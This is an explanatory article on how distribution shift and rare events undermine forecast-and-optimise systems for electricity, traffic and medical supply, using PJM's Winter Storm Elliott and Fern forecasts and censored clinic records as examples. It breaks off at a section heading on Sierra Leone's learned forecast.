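# Distribution shift and rare-event failures in systems that forecast and schedule electricity, traffic and medical supply

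## How forecasts, simulations and optimisers produce a schedule

A predictive optimisation system is software that forecasts an uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity demand, using a model learned from past records. It passes the forecast to an optimiser, an algorithm that picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost among those that satisfy a set of constraints. Operators of electricity grids, road networks and medical supply chains all have reason to want such software because they must commit resources before they know the demand. A power station can take hours to start, and a truck may have to leave the warehouse before the clinics on its route open.

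Operations research, the mathematical study of planning problems, has many names for combining prediction with optimisation. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2023) lists prescriptive optimization, predict-then-optimize and decision-focused learning among others. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues use the similar phrase "predictive optimization" for a different subject, machine-learning systems that predict a future outcome for an individual, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and use the prediction to decide how to treat that person. Their definition explicitly excludes traffic prediction.

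### From records to a schedule

Consider a depot that supplies rehydration salts to the clinics of one district. Each evening its staff must settle how many boxes to send the next day. Surplus boxes take up room and may expire, while a shortage leaves patients untreated. (The depot and its figures are invented.)

The chain starts with the depot's records. For each past day, they list how many boxes the clinics handed out and details that might help explain that number, such as the day of the week, the season and the highest temperature. These details are the inputs, written x, and the number of boxes is the quantity to forecast, written y.

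A learned forecast is a function h fitted to these pairs. The standard procedure, described in *Integrating Prediction/Estimation and Optimization with Applications in Operations Management* (Qi and Shen, 2022), is to search a family of functions for the one with the smallest average error on the records. The error is commonly the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Suppose the fitted function for the depot gives 200 boxes at 20 °C and 10 more for every degree above that. If the weather service expects 30 °C tomorrow, the forecast is 300 boxes. Some systems produce a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single number. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) argues that planners often need the range, because many decisions depend on the unlikely extremes as well as the middle.

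Many systems also include a simulator, a computer model of the grid, road network or supply chain used to train, tune or test a schedule before anyone applies it. The depot's simulator might model twelve trucks driving the district's roads at their usual speeds and list the clinics that would get their boxes after closing time. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a line is overloaded, engineers in electricity control rooms explore their options using forecasts, simulation tools and their own experience, and that much of this work is still manual.

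Traffic researchers rely more heavily on simulators, because a signal controller can be trained in one by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. The software tries signal settings, receives a score based on, say, queue length, and shifts towards the settings that score well. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a neural network estimates the total future score from choosing each possible green phase. The controller then selects the phase with the highest estimate. The same network handles both forecast and choice, without a separate optimiser.

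The depot keeps the two apart. Its optimiser takes the forecast of 300 boxes together with the capacity of the trucks, the drivers' hours and the stock on the shelves, and searches for the cheapest plan that respects all of them. In symbols, it solves

min c(w, ŷ) over all w in S,

where w is a plan, S the set of feasible plans, c the cost and ŷ = h(x) the forecast. Qi and Shen give a version for the grid with much the same form. The operator chooses how much electricity to generate in each of the coming periods, pays a penalty for every unit above demand and another for every unit below it, and may not change output by more than a fixed amount between one period and the next, because of physical limits in the grid. Real grid operators also face unit commitment, the decision, usually a day or more ahead, on which power plants will be running at all.

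This simplest form of the calculation treats the forecast ŷ as certain. Qi and Shen point out that the best plan for the forecast has no general guarantee of performing well under the actual demand, and that the extra cost, known as regret, can differ greatly between a forecast that is too low and one that is too high by the same amount.

After the trucks leave and the day ends, the clinics report what they handed out, and these figures become part of the records the depot next uses to refit its forecast. The system's decisions therefore affect its future training data. A clinic that ran out at noon reports only the boxes it had, however many patients came in the afternoon. Mathematical treatments often leave out this feedback loop. Qi and Shen, for instance, assume that the data predate the decision.

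### When the days ahead differ from the records

A forecast fitted to old records is useful tomorrow only if tomorrow resembles them. Two probability distributions make this precise. The training distribution P is the one that produced the records, and the deployment distribution Q is the one that produces the days on which the system has to work. Distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Each of them covers inputs and outcome together and splits into two factors:

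P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of day occurs, and P(y | x) describes how demand behaves on a day of that kind. Q splits in the same way, and P and Q can differ in either factor. Cheng and colleagues show that, for a single product with random demand, an order quantity fitted to P is too small if demand is higher under Q and too large if it is lower, even if the optimiser solves its problem exactly.

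In covariate shift, only the inputs change, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) while P(y | x) = Q(y | x). For example, the depot's records contain no day above 32 °C, and then a week of 38 °C arrives. The relationship between temperature and the district's need for salts has not changed, but the depot has no data at 38 °C. Extending the fitted line gives 380 boxes, but the true figure might be 500 if need climbs faster in extreme heat. A summer with more 30 °C days than usual is also a covariate shift, but a harmless one if the line fits well at 30 °C. Taschin and colleagues treat the problem as a lack of data points, which more training data can solve where it is available, but getting data may be impossible for a temperature the district has never recorded.

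Concept shift is a change in the relation between x and y, so that P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x). If the health ministry tells clinics to give each patient two boxes instead of one, a day of 30 °C now calls for about 600 boxes, and adding more records from before the new rule will not move the forecast towards that number. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reserves the term for cases where the inputs keep their old distribution, while Taschin and colleagues require only that the relation changes. The looser definition is more practical for emergencies, because a heatwave and a change in people's behaviour may well occur together.

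Whether an event counts as one kind of shift or the other depends partly on what the records include. In the traffic case that Taschin and colleagues describe, the same queue lengths at a junction can lead to very different traffic over the next minutes because the controller's inputs do not include the cause, such as an accident some streets away. The relation between queue and traffic therefore appears to have changed. If the accident were an input, the same event would be an unfamiliar value of x. Likewise, if the depot had recorded the dosing rule, the ministry's order would show up as a covariate shift.

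An error in an input is a different problem. Suppose the weather service forecasts 22 °C, but the day reaches 32 °C. The depot sends 220 boxes, when its model would have called for 320 given the right temperature. P and Q may be identical here and h may be good, so refitting h would not help. Such errors can also tend to be too high or too low. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that two AI weather models located the tropical cyclones of 2025 better than a leading physics-based system did, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds.

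These failures all look the same to the clinics, because in each case the boxes ran out. The depot can start to tell them apart by rerunning the model with the actual temperature. If the output then matches demand, the error came from the weather forecast. If the output is still wrong day after day, at temperatures the records cover well, the relation between temperature and demand has probably changed.

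The size of a shift is also a poor guide to the harm it does. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and the other with a cost that varies with conditions such as the weather. Adding 5 to the variable route's cost only in conditions where it is already more expensive creates a large distance between the old and new distributions by standard statistical measures, but doesn't change the right choice of route.

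### Why a rare event is not drift

Distribution shift that unfolds over time is called drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) classifies drift by how the change happens. A dosing rule that takes effect everywhere on 1 March causes sudden drift. If the clinics adopt the rule one after another, the drift is gradual, and old and new practice coexist for a while. Incremental drift passes through intermediate stages, as when the district's population grows a little every month. Recurrent drift returns to an earlier state, as happens each rainy season.

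In each of these cases, the new conditions last or return, and they produce data. Two weeks after the dosing rule changes, the depot has enough records under the new rule to refit the forecast, so the harm from the drift is roughly limited to those two weeks.

A rare event, meaning one with few or no examples in the training data, allows no such period of adjustment. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) does not count one-off deviations as drift, and adds that drift can only be observed indirectly, through samples in a moving window of recent data. A flood that cuts off half the district may be over before the window holds more than a day or two of data from it.

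A model can fail on a rare event without any shift in the strict sense. If the chance of a flood has always been one in forty each year, P and Q are the same distribution. But there is about a 93% chance that three years of records contain no flood, and a model fitted to records without one cannot learn from them how a flood affects demand.

A single example does not help much either. Suppose the depot's three years did include one flood day, and the fitted forecast was 600 boxes short on it. That miss adds only about half a box to the average error over 1,095 days. A fitting procedure that minimises squared error gives the miss more weight, but if the inputs don't mark the day as a flood, the procedure can only slightly adjust the forecast for all days with the same temperature. The remaining option is to extrapolate from milder events, but whether learned models can produce events more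 extreme than any in their training data is still an open question, according to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026).

An emergency can also damage several links of the chain at once. The flood raises the need for salts, so the forecast is wrong. It also closes roads that the simulator and the optimiser still treat as open, and it may cut the connection through which clinics report their stock. A larger safety stock at the depot would cover the forecast error, but the salts still couldn't be delivered along a closed road. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue more generally that AI in critical infrastructure can handle the kinds of variation represented in past data, but not cascading failures, for which electricity and communications are the hubs. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

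### Three degrees of automation

Whether a bad plan is carried out depends on what checks the optimiser's output must pass first. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that decides everything and ignores the human. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces the scale and criticises it for having only one dimension, on the ground that a design can combine high automation with high human control. For scheduling, three levels capture most of the important differences.

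The system recommends a plan, and no truck moves until the dispatcher approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen call this arrangement human-in-the-loop and recommend it for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure. A system can also recommend several plans. GridOptions, for example, gives operators a range of options with evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe it as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid).

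**The system acts unless a person objects.** The plan goes to the loading bay at ten in the evening unless the dispatcher stops it. Sharma and Pursiainen call this human-on-the-loop, and they regard the distinction between it and human-in-the-loop as the crucial one, because the decision no longer requires a person's approval. The plan goes ahead even if the dispatcher is dealing with a broken-down truck at ten o'clock and hasn't read it.

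**The system acts at once.** Machines load the trucks as soon as the optimiser finishes, and the dispatcher finds out afterwards, if at all. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this for routine operation and for tasks too fast for people, such as balancing grid load within milliseconds, provided the design includes safeguards. They also describe a fourth mode, human-in-command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds for the software. Those limits can apply at any of the three degrees.

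A check counts as review only if it happens before the output takes effect and is done by a person with the time and authority to change that output. In practice, the degree of human oversight in a control room varies by task. CAISO's *Real-Time Market Activities* (2024), the California grid operator's written procedure, makes a dispatcher responsible for reviewing the market software's instructions and allowing them to go out to the companies that run the power plants. The dispatcher also checks the demand forecast and can adjust it. Short-term unit commitment, by contrast, runs automatically at a set time. The dispatcher then determines whether it ran properly and whether its output is feasible. If the results are acceptable, the procedure calls for no action.

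## Electricity demand forecasts outside their training data

Grid operators can store little of the electricity they deliver, so generation has to match demand from minute to minute, even though some power stations need days' notice to start. PJM runs the high-voltage grid in 13 US states between New Jersey and Illinois, and its *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) describes in detail how PJM plans for this.

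### From weather forecast to running plants

Starting six days ahead, three commercial vendors send PJM hourly weather forecasts for 28 stations. PJM averages them, giving more weight to the vendors that have performed better, and feeds the result into several models it has trained on three years of past demand. The models also use the day of the week and holidays. Each model forecasts demand, and PJM combines these forecasts in a second weighted average. PJM repeats the calculation every hour as new weather forecasts and meter readings come in.

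The day before delivery, staff compare the forecast with the models' recent performance and known biases, and agree adjustments with the dispatchers. They give holidays extra attention because closed schools and businesses change how people use electricity. At least two days before a holiday, staff check how large the models' errors were on the same holiday in earlier years and correct for any bias that repeats.

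Two rounds of optimisation then settle most of the unit commitment. The first is the day-ahead market, which closes at 11:00. Companies that supply homes and businesses bid for the electricity they expect to need, generators offer their plants, and an optimiser finds the cheapest way to serve the bids within the limits of the transmission lines. This round uses the demand in the bids, not PJM's forecast. The second round, the Reliability Assessment Commitment, starts after 16:15 and does use the forecast. The optimiser adds plants until there is enough capacity for the forecast demand plus a reserve, which is spare capacity to cover forecast errors and breakdowns.

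On the day itself, dispatch software resets the output of the running plants every few minutes. It can make up for a poor forecast only with plants that are already running or can start quickly, such as combustion turbines. A plant that needs a day to start has to be in the plan already.

### Why the models extrapolate badly

In an invented example, the coldest morning in the training data was 10 °F (−12 °C), when demand was 120 gigawatts (GW). Near that temperature, demand rose by 0.8 GW for each degree Fahrenheit of cooling. The weather service now expects 0 °F. A straight-line model extends this trend and predicts 128 GW. A decision tree, which groups past days and predicts the average demand of the matching group, puts the new morning in its coldest group and predicts at most 120 GW. Neither model was trained on a morning as cold as 0 °F. If demand climbs more steeply in deep cold, for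 example because heat pumps switch on their electric back-up heaters, actual demand might be 135 GW.

Averaging the two models' forecasts gives 124 GW, which is still far too low. Averaging helps when the models' errors are unrelated and partly cancel. Models trained on the same three years of data all lack examples of the same cold mornings, so their forecasts may well be wrong in the same direction.

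A day can also be unfamiliar because of a combination of inputs. A simple model might have the form

ŷ = a + f(temperature) + g(holiday),

where ŷ is the forecast and a is a constant. The term f grows as the temperature falls, and g is negative because workplaces close. The form of the equation assumes that a holiday takes the same amount off demand at every temperature. That may be roughly right for a mild Christmas and badly wrong for a bitterly cold one, when families are at home with the heating turned up. Only records of very cold holidays could settle the matter. PJM's training data for the winter of 2022 ran from mid-2019 to mid-2022 and so held just three Christmases, two of them during the pandemic.

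### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

Winter Storm Elliott crossed the central and eastern United States between 21 and 26 December 2022 and was at its worst on 23 and 24 December. S&P Global (2023) reported that the temperature in parts of PJM's territory fell by 29 °F (16 °C) in twelve hours, breaking the 2014 record of 22 °F.

PJM forecast a peak of 126,968 MW for 23 December, but demand reached 136,010 MW, so the forecast was 6.6% below actual demand. For 24 December it forecast 121,723 MW and demand reached 131,113 MW, an error of 7.2%. MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest and part of the South, forecast 100,033 MW for 23 December, and demand reached 105,916 MW. MISO described this error, about 5.5%, as "abnormally high" in its January report. SPP, which runs the grid on the central plains, reported a 9% error during a storm that brought record winter demand of about 47,200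 MW. According to S&P Global, grid operators usually aim for an error of no more than 3%.

Accounts of PJM's peak on 23 December differ. S&P Global gave roughly 140,500 MW and cited a PJM spokesperson as saying this was 8% above a forecast of 127,000 MW, but it is almost 11% above. An early news account, Energy Connects' *Biggest US Grid Had 23% Power-Plant Failure in December Storm*, put the excess at 10%. PJM's event report gives a peak of 136,010 MW, which adds back the demand that customers cut at PJM's request. It is the better source because it came later and its hourly figures, including 133,096 MW for the hour ending at 22:00, are consistent with that peak. PJM's *January Cold Weather Operations* (2026) gives a much lower peak of 128.6 GW in a table marked as preliminary, but this is below the load that the event report gives for two separate hours that evening.

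All three operators gave similar explanations, each describing covariate shift. PJM stated that "the model had never seen the conditions that occurred on Dec. 23". A MISO spokesperson said that past Decembers had "zero days that came close to matching the expected temperatures". SPP did not have enough data on extreme wind chill to judge its effect on demand.

The cold of 23 and 24 December 2022 was not unprecedented for PJM's grid. PJM's own comparison of cold spells lists the average effective temperature across its territory, which accounts for wind. It was −7 °F on both days, compared with −11 °F on 7 January 2014, −7 °F on 20 February 2015 and −5 °F on 31 January 2019. But all three earlier days fell before the training data began in mid-2019.

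A longer window would have included those days, but also older habits of electricity use. It might still not have been enough, because none of the three days was near Christmas, and PJM lists several other features that made Elliott unusual, including the speed of the temperature drop, strong winds, heavy ice and snow, and the early date. Christmas Eve had last fallen on a Saturday in 2016. Throughout the night before Christmas Eve, demand stayed above the highest level reached on any 24 December in the previous ten years.

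New England's experience fits the operators' explanation. ISO New England forecast its peak closely, and its spokesperson suggested that temperatures there had been less abnormal, so the software had more comparable days to draw on. He also mentioned that New Englanders depend less on electricity for heating, but said he could not point to anything specific. The forecasts were worse outside peak hours, when the Arctic air moved further east than forecasters had projected.

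That last error came from the weather forecast, and other operators had similar trouble. SPP said its models may have lowered their demand forecasts because snow and ice were expected, but neither arrived. In Texas, temperatures fell further and faster than the national weather models had predicted, and a recent software upgrade had caused a separate fault in the demand forecasts. PJM names extreme weather and the holiday as the main causes of its error, so it is unclear how much a perfect temperature forecast would have reduced it.

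PJM examined one form of concept shift. If many households had switched from gas to electric heating since the training data began, demand at a given temperature would have risen. Staff checked federal statistics on electric heating and found no sign of a change large enough to explain the error.

Forecasters and dispatchers also adjusted the forecast by hand, with mixed results. On 22 December, they raised the next day's peak from 124,600 MW to about 127,000 MW, which brought it closer to actual demand. On 23 December, as they prepared the next day's forecast, demand was running below expectations. They concluded that the holiday was reducing demand and would continue to do so, and they lowered a preliminary forecast of 124,000 MW to 121,723 MW, almost 9,400 MW below the demand that followed. PJM had tended to forecast too much holiday demand in earlier years, and the team had strengthened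 its procedures to correct for that.

### Forecast error and plant failures

Error in the demand forecast was not the main reason PJM came close to blackouts during Winter Storm Elliott. PJM entered 23 December with about 158,000 MW of operating capacity for a forecast peak of 127,000 MW, a margin of about 31,000 MW. The 9,000 MW of unexpected demand alone would have used less than a third of that margin.

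The rest of the margin disappeared because plants failed. Outages in PJM's territory rose by about 32,600 MW, from 13,449 MW at 5:00 on 23 December to 46,036 MW at 6:00 the next morning. This increase was about three and a half times the error in the demand forecast for 24 December. PJM also lacked the spare power to refill its pumped-storage reservoirs overnight, which left those plants with very little water for the morning.

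The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) counted 90,500 MW of simultaneous unplanned outages across the eastern US grid in their *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023). Utilities in the Southeast had to cut off more than 5,400 MW of demand in rotating blackouts, while PJM, MISO and SPP declared emergencies but avoided them. FERC and NERC's presentation *December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott Grid Operations* (2023) attributes 41% of the failed capacity to mechanical or electrical faults, 31% to freezing and 24% to fuel problems. The mechanical and electrical faults became more common as the temperature fell, so most of the lost supply can also be traced to the cold.

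The forecast error and the plant failures interacted. Because PJM expected a large surplus, it did not call on plants with long start-up times or bring others back early from maintenance. By the evening of 23 December it was too late to start about 3,000 MW of slow plants, and another 1,692 MW in maintenance needed 72 hours of notice. These plants totaled about 4,700 MW, which is roughly half the demand forecast error and small compared with the capacity that failed.

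PJM's plan also relied on supply forecasts, and several of them were much less accurate than the demand forecast. Recent experience suggested that 5% to 10% of generation might fail in bitter cold, but the rate during Elliott reached 24%. PJM expected gas production in the Appalachian region to fall by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, as it typically did in cold weather, but it fell by closer to 10 billion. Customers who had agreed to cut demand by 4,336 MW on request cut it by about 1,100 MW on 23 December. In 92% of cases, PJM learned of a plant's failure less than an hour beforehand or after it had happened, so the commitment software still treated plants that could not run as available.

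The plant failures also had a precedent. PJM lost 22% of its generation during the cold spell of January 2014, though the highest outage rates in the two winters before Winter Storm Elliott were only 7.9% and 7.6%.

### Winter Storm Fern, January 2026

Three years later, PJM made the opposite error and forecast too much demand. Winter Storm Fern brought snow and ice between 23 and 26 January 2026, and the cold lasted until the end of the month. On 22 January, PJM forecast that demand would reach 147,347 MW at 8:00 on 27 January, above the winter record of about 144 GW set in January 2025. Demand on 27 January peaked at about 136 GW. The highest demand of the cold spell was 140,049 MW, on 29 January.

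| Day | Forecast peak | Date of forecast | Actual peak | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 147.3 GW | 22 January | 136.4 GW | 8.0% |
| 28 January | 144.4 GW | 27 January | 136.6 GW | 5.7% |
| 29 January | 145.3 GW | 27 January | 139.0 GW | 4.5% |
| 30 January | 148.0 GW | 27 January | 138.5 GW | 6.9% |

The forecasts for the last three days are PJM's, as reported at the time by the news blog PA Environment Daily (2026). The actual peaks come from PJM's preliminary table and are slightly lower than its instantaneous readings, presumably because the table lists hourly averages.

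Later forecasts were often more accurate. By the evening of 29 January, PJM had lowered its forecast for the next morning from 148.0 to 141.7 GW. But its forecast for 27 January barely changed, and was still 147.2 GW at 18:00 the day before. Smith and Kimmel of PJM reported a 7.65% error for that day's peak in *System Operations Report* (2026), compared with an average peak error of 1.87% for the month.

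The first of the two reasons PJM gives is that the weather forecast was too cold. Effective temperatures on 27 January were 6 °F (about 3 °C) warmer than the forecast of 22 January, and those on 30 January were 5 °F warmer than forecast. This is an input error, like the depot's wrong temperature in the previous section.

The second reason is that schools and government offices closed. Schools announce closures between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., which is after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for publishing its day-ahead forecast but before the morning peak between 7 and 9 a.m. Even when PJM learns of closures in time, it receives no data in a common format and has no simple way to convert the closures into megawatts. PJM also says that remote work has made closures more common.

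The closures are a concept shift for a model that has no data on them. Electricity demand is lower on a Tuesday at 4 °F with the schools shut than on an ordinary Tuesday at the same temperature. A perfect weather forecast would not remove this part of the error, but with a timely and usable record of closures, the model could treat them as an ordinary input.

PJM's figures allow a rough estimate of how much each cause contributed. To explain why 147 GW had seemed reasonable, PJM compared the forecast with the record day in January 2025. It allowed about 2 GW for growth in demand and another 2 GW because the forecast was 2 °F colder, which implies about 1 GW per degree. An error of 6 °F would then account for about 6 GW of the 11 GW miss on 27 January, leaving about 5 GW for everything else. By the same calculation, temperature would account for 5 GW of the 9.5 GW miss on 30 January.

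This is a crude version of rerunning the model with the actual weather, and it depends on a single comparison between two days. Demand may not change by the same amount for every degree. The remainder may also include an overestimate of the year's growth, so it is an upper limit on the effect of closures only if the other assumptions hold. PJM says it understands the effect of temperature better than the effect of closures.

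The error mattered more because PJM had to act on the early forecast. In severe cold, pipelines require gas plants to burn fuel at a steady rate, and plants may have to buy gas for a whole weekend in one block. PJM had until 9:00 on Friday 23 January to make its weekend gas commitments, which covered 10:00 on Saturday to 10:00 on Tuesday 27 January. The forecast put the peak demand for that period at 8:00 on Tuesday, 95 hours after the deadline.

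PJM had to commit plants early, mainly because of fuel constraints and the risk that plants would fail to start in the cold. It scheduled gas-only combustion turbines and steam plants in advance because they had no second fuel. In *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), Romero Luna of Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, lists about 13,900 MW of capacity with exceptions to the usual limits on minimum run time because of pipeline restrictions. About 9,000 MW of PJM's capacity cannot start reliably at temperatures between 10 and 20 °F, so it is safer to have those plants running before the temperature drops. PJM had not needed to commit any gas plants in advance during a milder cold spell the week before.

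Companies bidding for electricity in the day-ahead market had asked for 137,183 MW for the morning peak on 27 January, about 10,000 MW below PJM's forecast and within 1% of actual demand. This is weak evidence that they had a better forecast, because their bids for the morning peak were below PJM's forecast on every day of the cold spell, and on 30 January they fell almost 6,000 MW short of what customers used. PJM covers such gaps by committing more plants outside the market.

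According to Romero Luna, plants whose costs exceeded their market revenue received $805 million in payments over the ten days from 24 January. The forecast explains only part of this sum, because gas was extremely expensive and PJM was scheduling plants early to manage fuel and start-up risks as well as high expected demand. The early scheduling also helped limit fuel-related outages, which peaked at 1,600 MW in Fern, compared with about 9,500 MW in Elliott. Romero Luna credits PJM's cautious operation for the drop. Steadier gas production probably contributed too, since output in the Northeast fell by only about 5% in Fern, compared with about 30% in Elliott.

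### Lockdowns and adaptation

The lockdowns of 2020 changed electricity demand in the same way as a snow day, but for weeks at a time. Offices, shops and factories closed, so the usual relation between temperature, weekday and demand no longer held. The lockdowns lasted long enough for a model to learn the new relation from data collected during them.

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude studied the French case in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2021). Models trained on earlier years performed poorly once the lockdown began. The researchers let the models' coefficients change as new demand figures arrived, with the help of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity that moves over time. In simplified form, the update is

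θ_new = θ_old + K · (y − ŷ),

where θ stands for the coefficients, y for actual demand, ŷ for the forecast and K for the size of the correction. A large K adapts quickly but also reacts to chance variation. With a small K the forecast is steadier, and it stays wrong for longer after a real change. The researchers also used data from Italy, where the lockdown had started earlier, to anticipate the change in France. The adapted models made clearly smaller errors than the fixed ones.

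This kind of adaptation offers much less protection against a storm like Elliott, because the first large error comes with the first peak, after the operator has decided which slow-starting plants to run. Correcting for recent errors can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. PJM's staff made a similar correction by hand on 23 December 2022, when they used that day's low demand to lower the next day's forecast.

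### Data centres as a lasting shift

Data centres permanently change the relation between weather and electricity demand. A new data centre adds load at every temperature, and demand does not return to its old level as it did after the lockdowns. PJM lists data centres, rooftop solar panels and new types of appliance among the reasons why demand at a given temperature changes over time. It monitors the relation and retrains its models when needed.

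Suppose demand at a given temperature grows by 2 GW a year, the amount PJM allowed for growth from all causes between January 2025 and January 2026. A model fitted to the last three years, with no term for growth, would, on average, reflect demand from a year and a half ago. Its forecasts would start about 3 GW too low, and the error would grow by 2 GW a year if nobody updated the model. Hourly updates from meter readings can remove much of this error from tomorrow's forecast, because most of the data centres that will run tomorrow are already running today.

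Forecasts for years ahead cannot use such readings. In *Load Forecasting for a Structurally Uncertain Grid* (2026), Chernyakhovskiy of the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US energy research centre, estimates that data centres can change projections of demand by a factor of 2 to 10 within the same planning period. In Texas, a projection that includes every request for a grid connection shows peak demand growing fourfold by 2032.

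Chernyakhovskiy separates two sources of uncertainty. The first is whether a planned data centre will be built. His method assigns a probability of 100% to sites in operation, 95% to those under construction and 50% to those in planning. Three sites of 100 MW, one at each stage, would count as 245 MW on average. The planned site will draw either its full load or none, so the average is more accurate for a large group of projects than for one town's substation.

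The second source is how much electricity a finished site will use. Three factors matter here:

| Factor | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing capacity in use | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Total power divided by computing power (mainly cooling) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Peak demand divided by average demand | 1.0 | 1.15 | 1.3 |

If the three factors simply multiply, a site with 100 MW of computing equipment has a most likely peak of about 105 MW. The low values together give 44 MW and the high values 211 MW, though all three are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. Even for a site that certainly exists, this range is wide compared with the errors of 5% to 9% that caused concern during Elliott.

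Chernyakhovskiy concludes that "weather precision on an inaccurate baseline is false precision". In a ten-year projection, an error in the number of data centres can easily outweigh any improvement in how temperature is modelled. Weather remains important for the next day's forecast. Data centres' cooling systems also respond to the weather, but current data don't yet show how they perform in extreme conditions such as heatwaves, which Chernyakhovskiy lists among the subjects his laboratory still has to study.

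## Medical supply records that misstate need

Electricity meters record nearly everything that customers use, and PJM could add back the demand that customers cut at its request during Winter Storm Elliott. Clinics and hospitals rarely have an equivalent measure of need. They record what staff handed out or ordered, and either can differ greatly from what patients needed. A forecast fitted to these records can be wrong even when future conditions resemble past ones, because the outcome y in the training data is wrong.

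### Who forecasts, orders and approves

In Sierra Leone, public clinics give free medicines to pregnant women and to children under five. International donors provide most of the supply, and the National Medical Supplies Agency distributes it quarterly. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency allocated medicines before it adopted a learned forecast. Each facility requested an amount based on its average consumption over the previous three months. The agency used an Excel tool to divide the national stock among types of facility and then among 16 districts, according to population, poverty and the requests. District pharmacists divided each district's share among its clinics. They often changed the tool's figures substantially because they thought the figures did not match what the clinics needed.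 Agency officials estimated that about 42% of facility requests went unfilled.

Blood banks work on a much shorter cycle because platelets, which help blood clot, keep for only five to seven days, and testing takes about two of those days. Motamedi, Dawson and colleagues (2024), in *Demand forecasting for platelet usage*, studied four hospitals in Hamilton, Ontario, which order platelets from a regional centre for the next day. Hospitals that run short can place an urgent same-day order at a higher price. About 14% of the hospitals' orders were urgent, and they threw away about 9% of their platelets. The hospitals decide what to order, and the regional centre cannot see how much they already hold.

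Governments plan years ahead for the protective equipment they would need in a pandemic and keep it in national stockpiles. They cannot predict that need from routine consumption records, so they have to choose a scenario to plan for.

### How stock-outs lower the forecast

A clinic that runs out of a medicine cannot hand out any more of it, so its recorded use has a ceiling:

recorded use = min(need, stock).

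Statisticians call such a record censored, because it shows only that need was at least as large as the recorded figure.

Suppose a clinic's patients need 90, 110 and 150 boxes in three successive months, and the clinic has 100 boxes each month. It records 90, 100 and 100 boxes handed out, an average of 97, while the true average need is 117. If a planner treats the recorded average as the need and delivers 97 boxes a month, and patients need the same amounts over the next three months, the clinic records 90, 97 and 97, and the average falls to 95. The table continues this invented example, with rounded averages and no stock carried over between months.

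| Monthly delivery | Recorded use | Average recorded use | Unmet need over three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90, 100, 100 | 97 | 60 |
| 97 | 90, 97, 97 | 95 | 66 |
| 95 | 90, 95, 95 | 93 | 70 |
| 90 (eventual level) | 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 80 |

Deliveries gradually fall towards 90, the lowest of the three needs. At that level, recorded use equals the forecast every month. A planner who compares the two finds no error, although the clinic is failing to supply 80 of the 350 boxes its patients need, or 23%. Retraining the forecast more often makes deliveries fall faster, even though retraining helps against most kinds of drift.

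Like this rule, Sierra Leone's old procedure based requests on three months of past consumption. But facility staff could use their own judgement when filing requests, and pharmacists could correct them, so it is unclear how far deliveries actually spiralled downwards.

Ignoring the months in which the clinic ran out makes the estimate in the example worse. Only the first month remains, and the average drops from 97 to 90, because the clinic ran out in the months when need was high. A better method keeps the other two months and treats each as evidence that need was at least 100. The model must then assume how need is distributed above 100, because the record would look the same whether patients had needed 110 boxes or 1,000. Staff could also log the patients they turn away. The log would count people twice if they came back the next day, but it would contain some information about need above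 100.

### How panic orders raise the forecast

Orders can also overstate need. Suppose a clinic uses 100 boxes a week and keeps two weeks' supply, or 200 boxes, in reserve. Its manager hears that a shortage is coming and decides to hold four weeks' supply. That week the clinic orders 300 boxes, 100 to replace what it used and 200 to build up its reserve.

The district store that fills the order also keeps two weeks' supply. Its software treats 300 boxes as the new weekly demand and raises the store's target reserve from 200 boxes to 600. The store orders 700 boxes from the manufacturer, 300 for the clinic and 400 for its own shelves, although patients are still using 100 boxes a week.

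A week later, the clinic goes back to ordering 100. The store's target returns to 200, and the store orders nothing for four weeks while it works off the surplus. A model fitted to the manufacturer's order book would learn a sevenfold surge followed by a collapse, although patient need neither rose sevenfold nor collapsed. Supply-chain researchers call this growth in variation from one link to the next the bullwhip effect.

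One aim of the Hamilton study is to reduce the bullwhip effect. Motamedi and colleagues point out that the hospitals hold extra platelets because demand varies so much, and that this surplus hides the real demand from the supplier. They therefore forecast units transfused rather than units ordered. Even a doctor's request can overstate need. Farrington (2024) studies blood units that a hospital's blood bank issues on request and gets back unused.

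Rationing gives buyers another reason to inflate their orders. If a supplier fills 40% of every order, a hospital that needs 100 bags of fluid can get them by ordering 250. The supplier can remove this incentive by basing each hospital's share on its past purchases. But if a hospital was already short during the baseline period, its past purchases understate its need, and a share based on them will prolong the shortage.

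### A learned forecast for Sierra Leone's clinics

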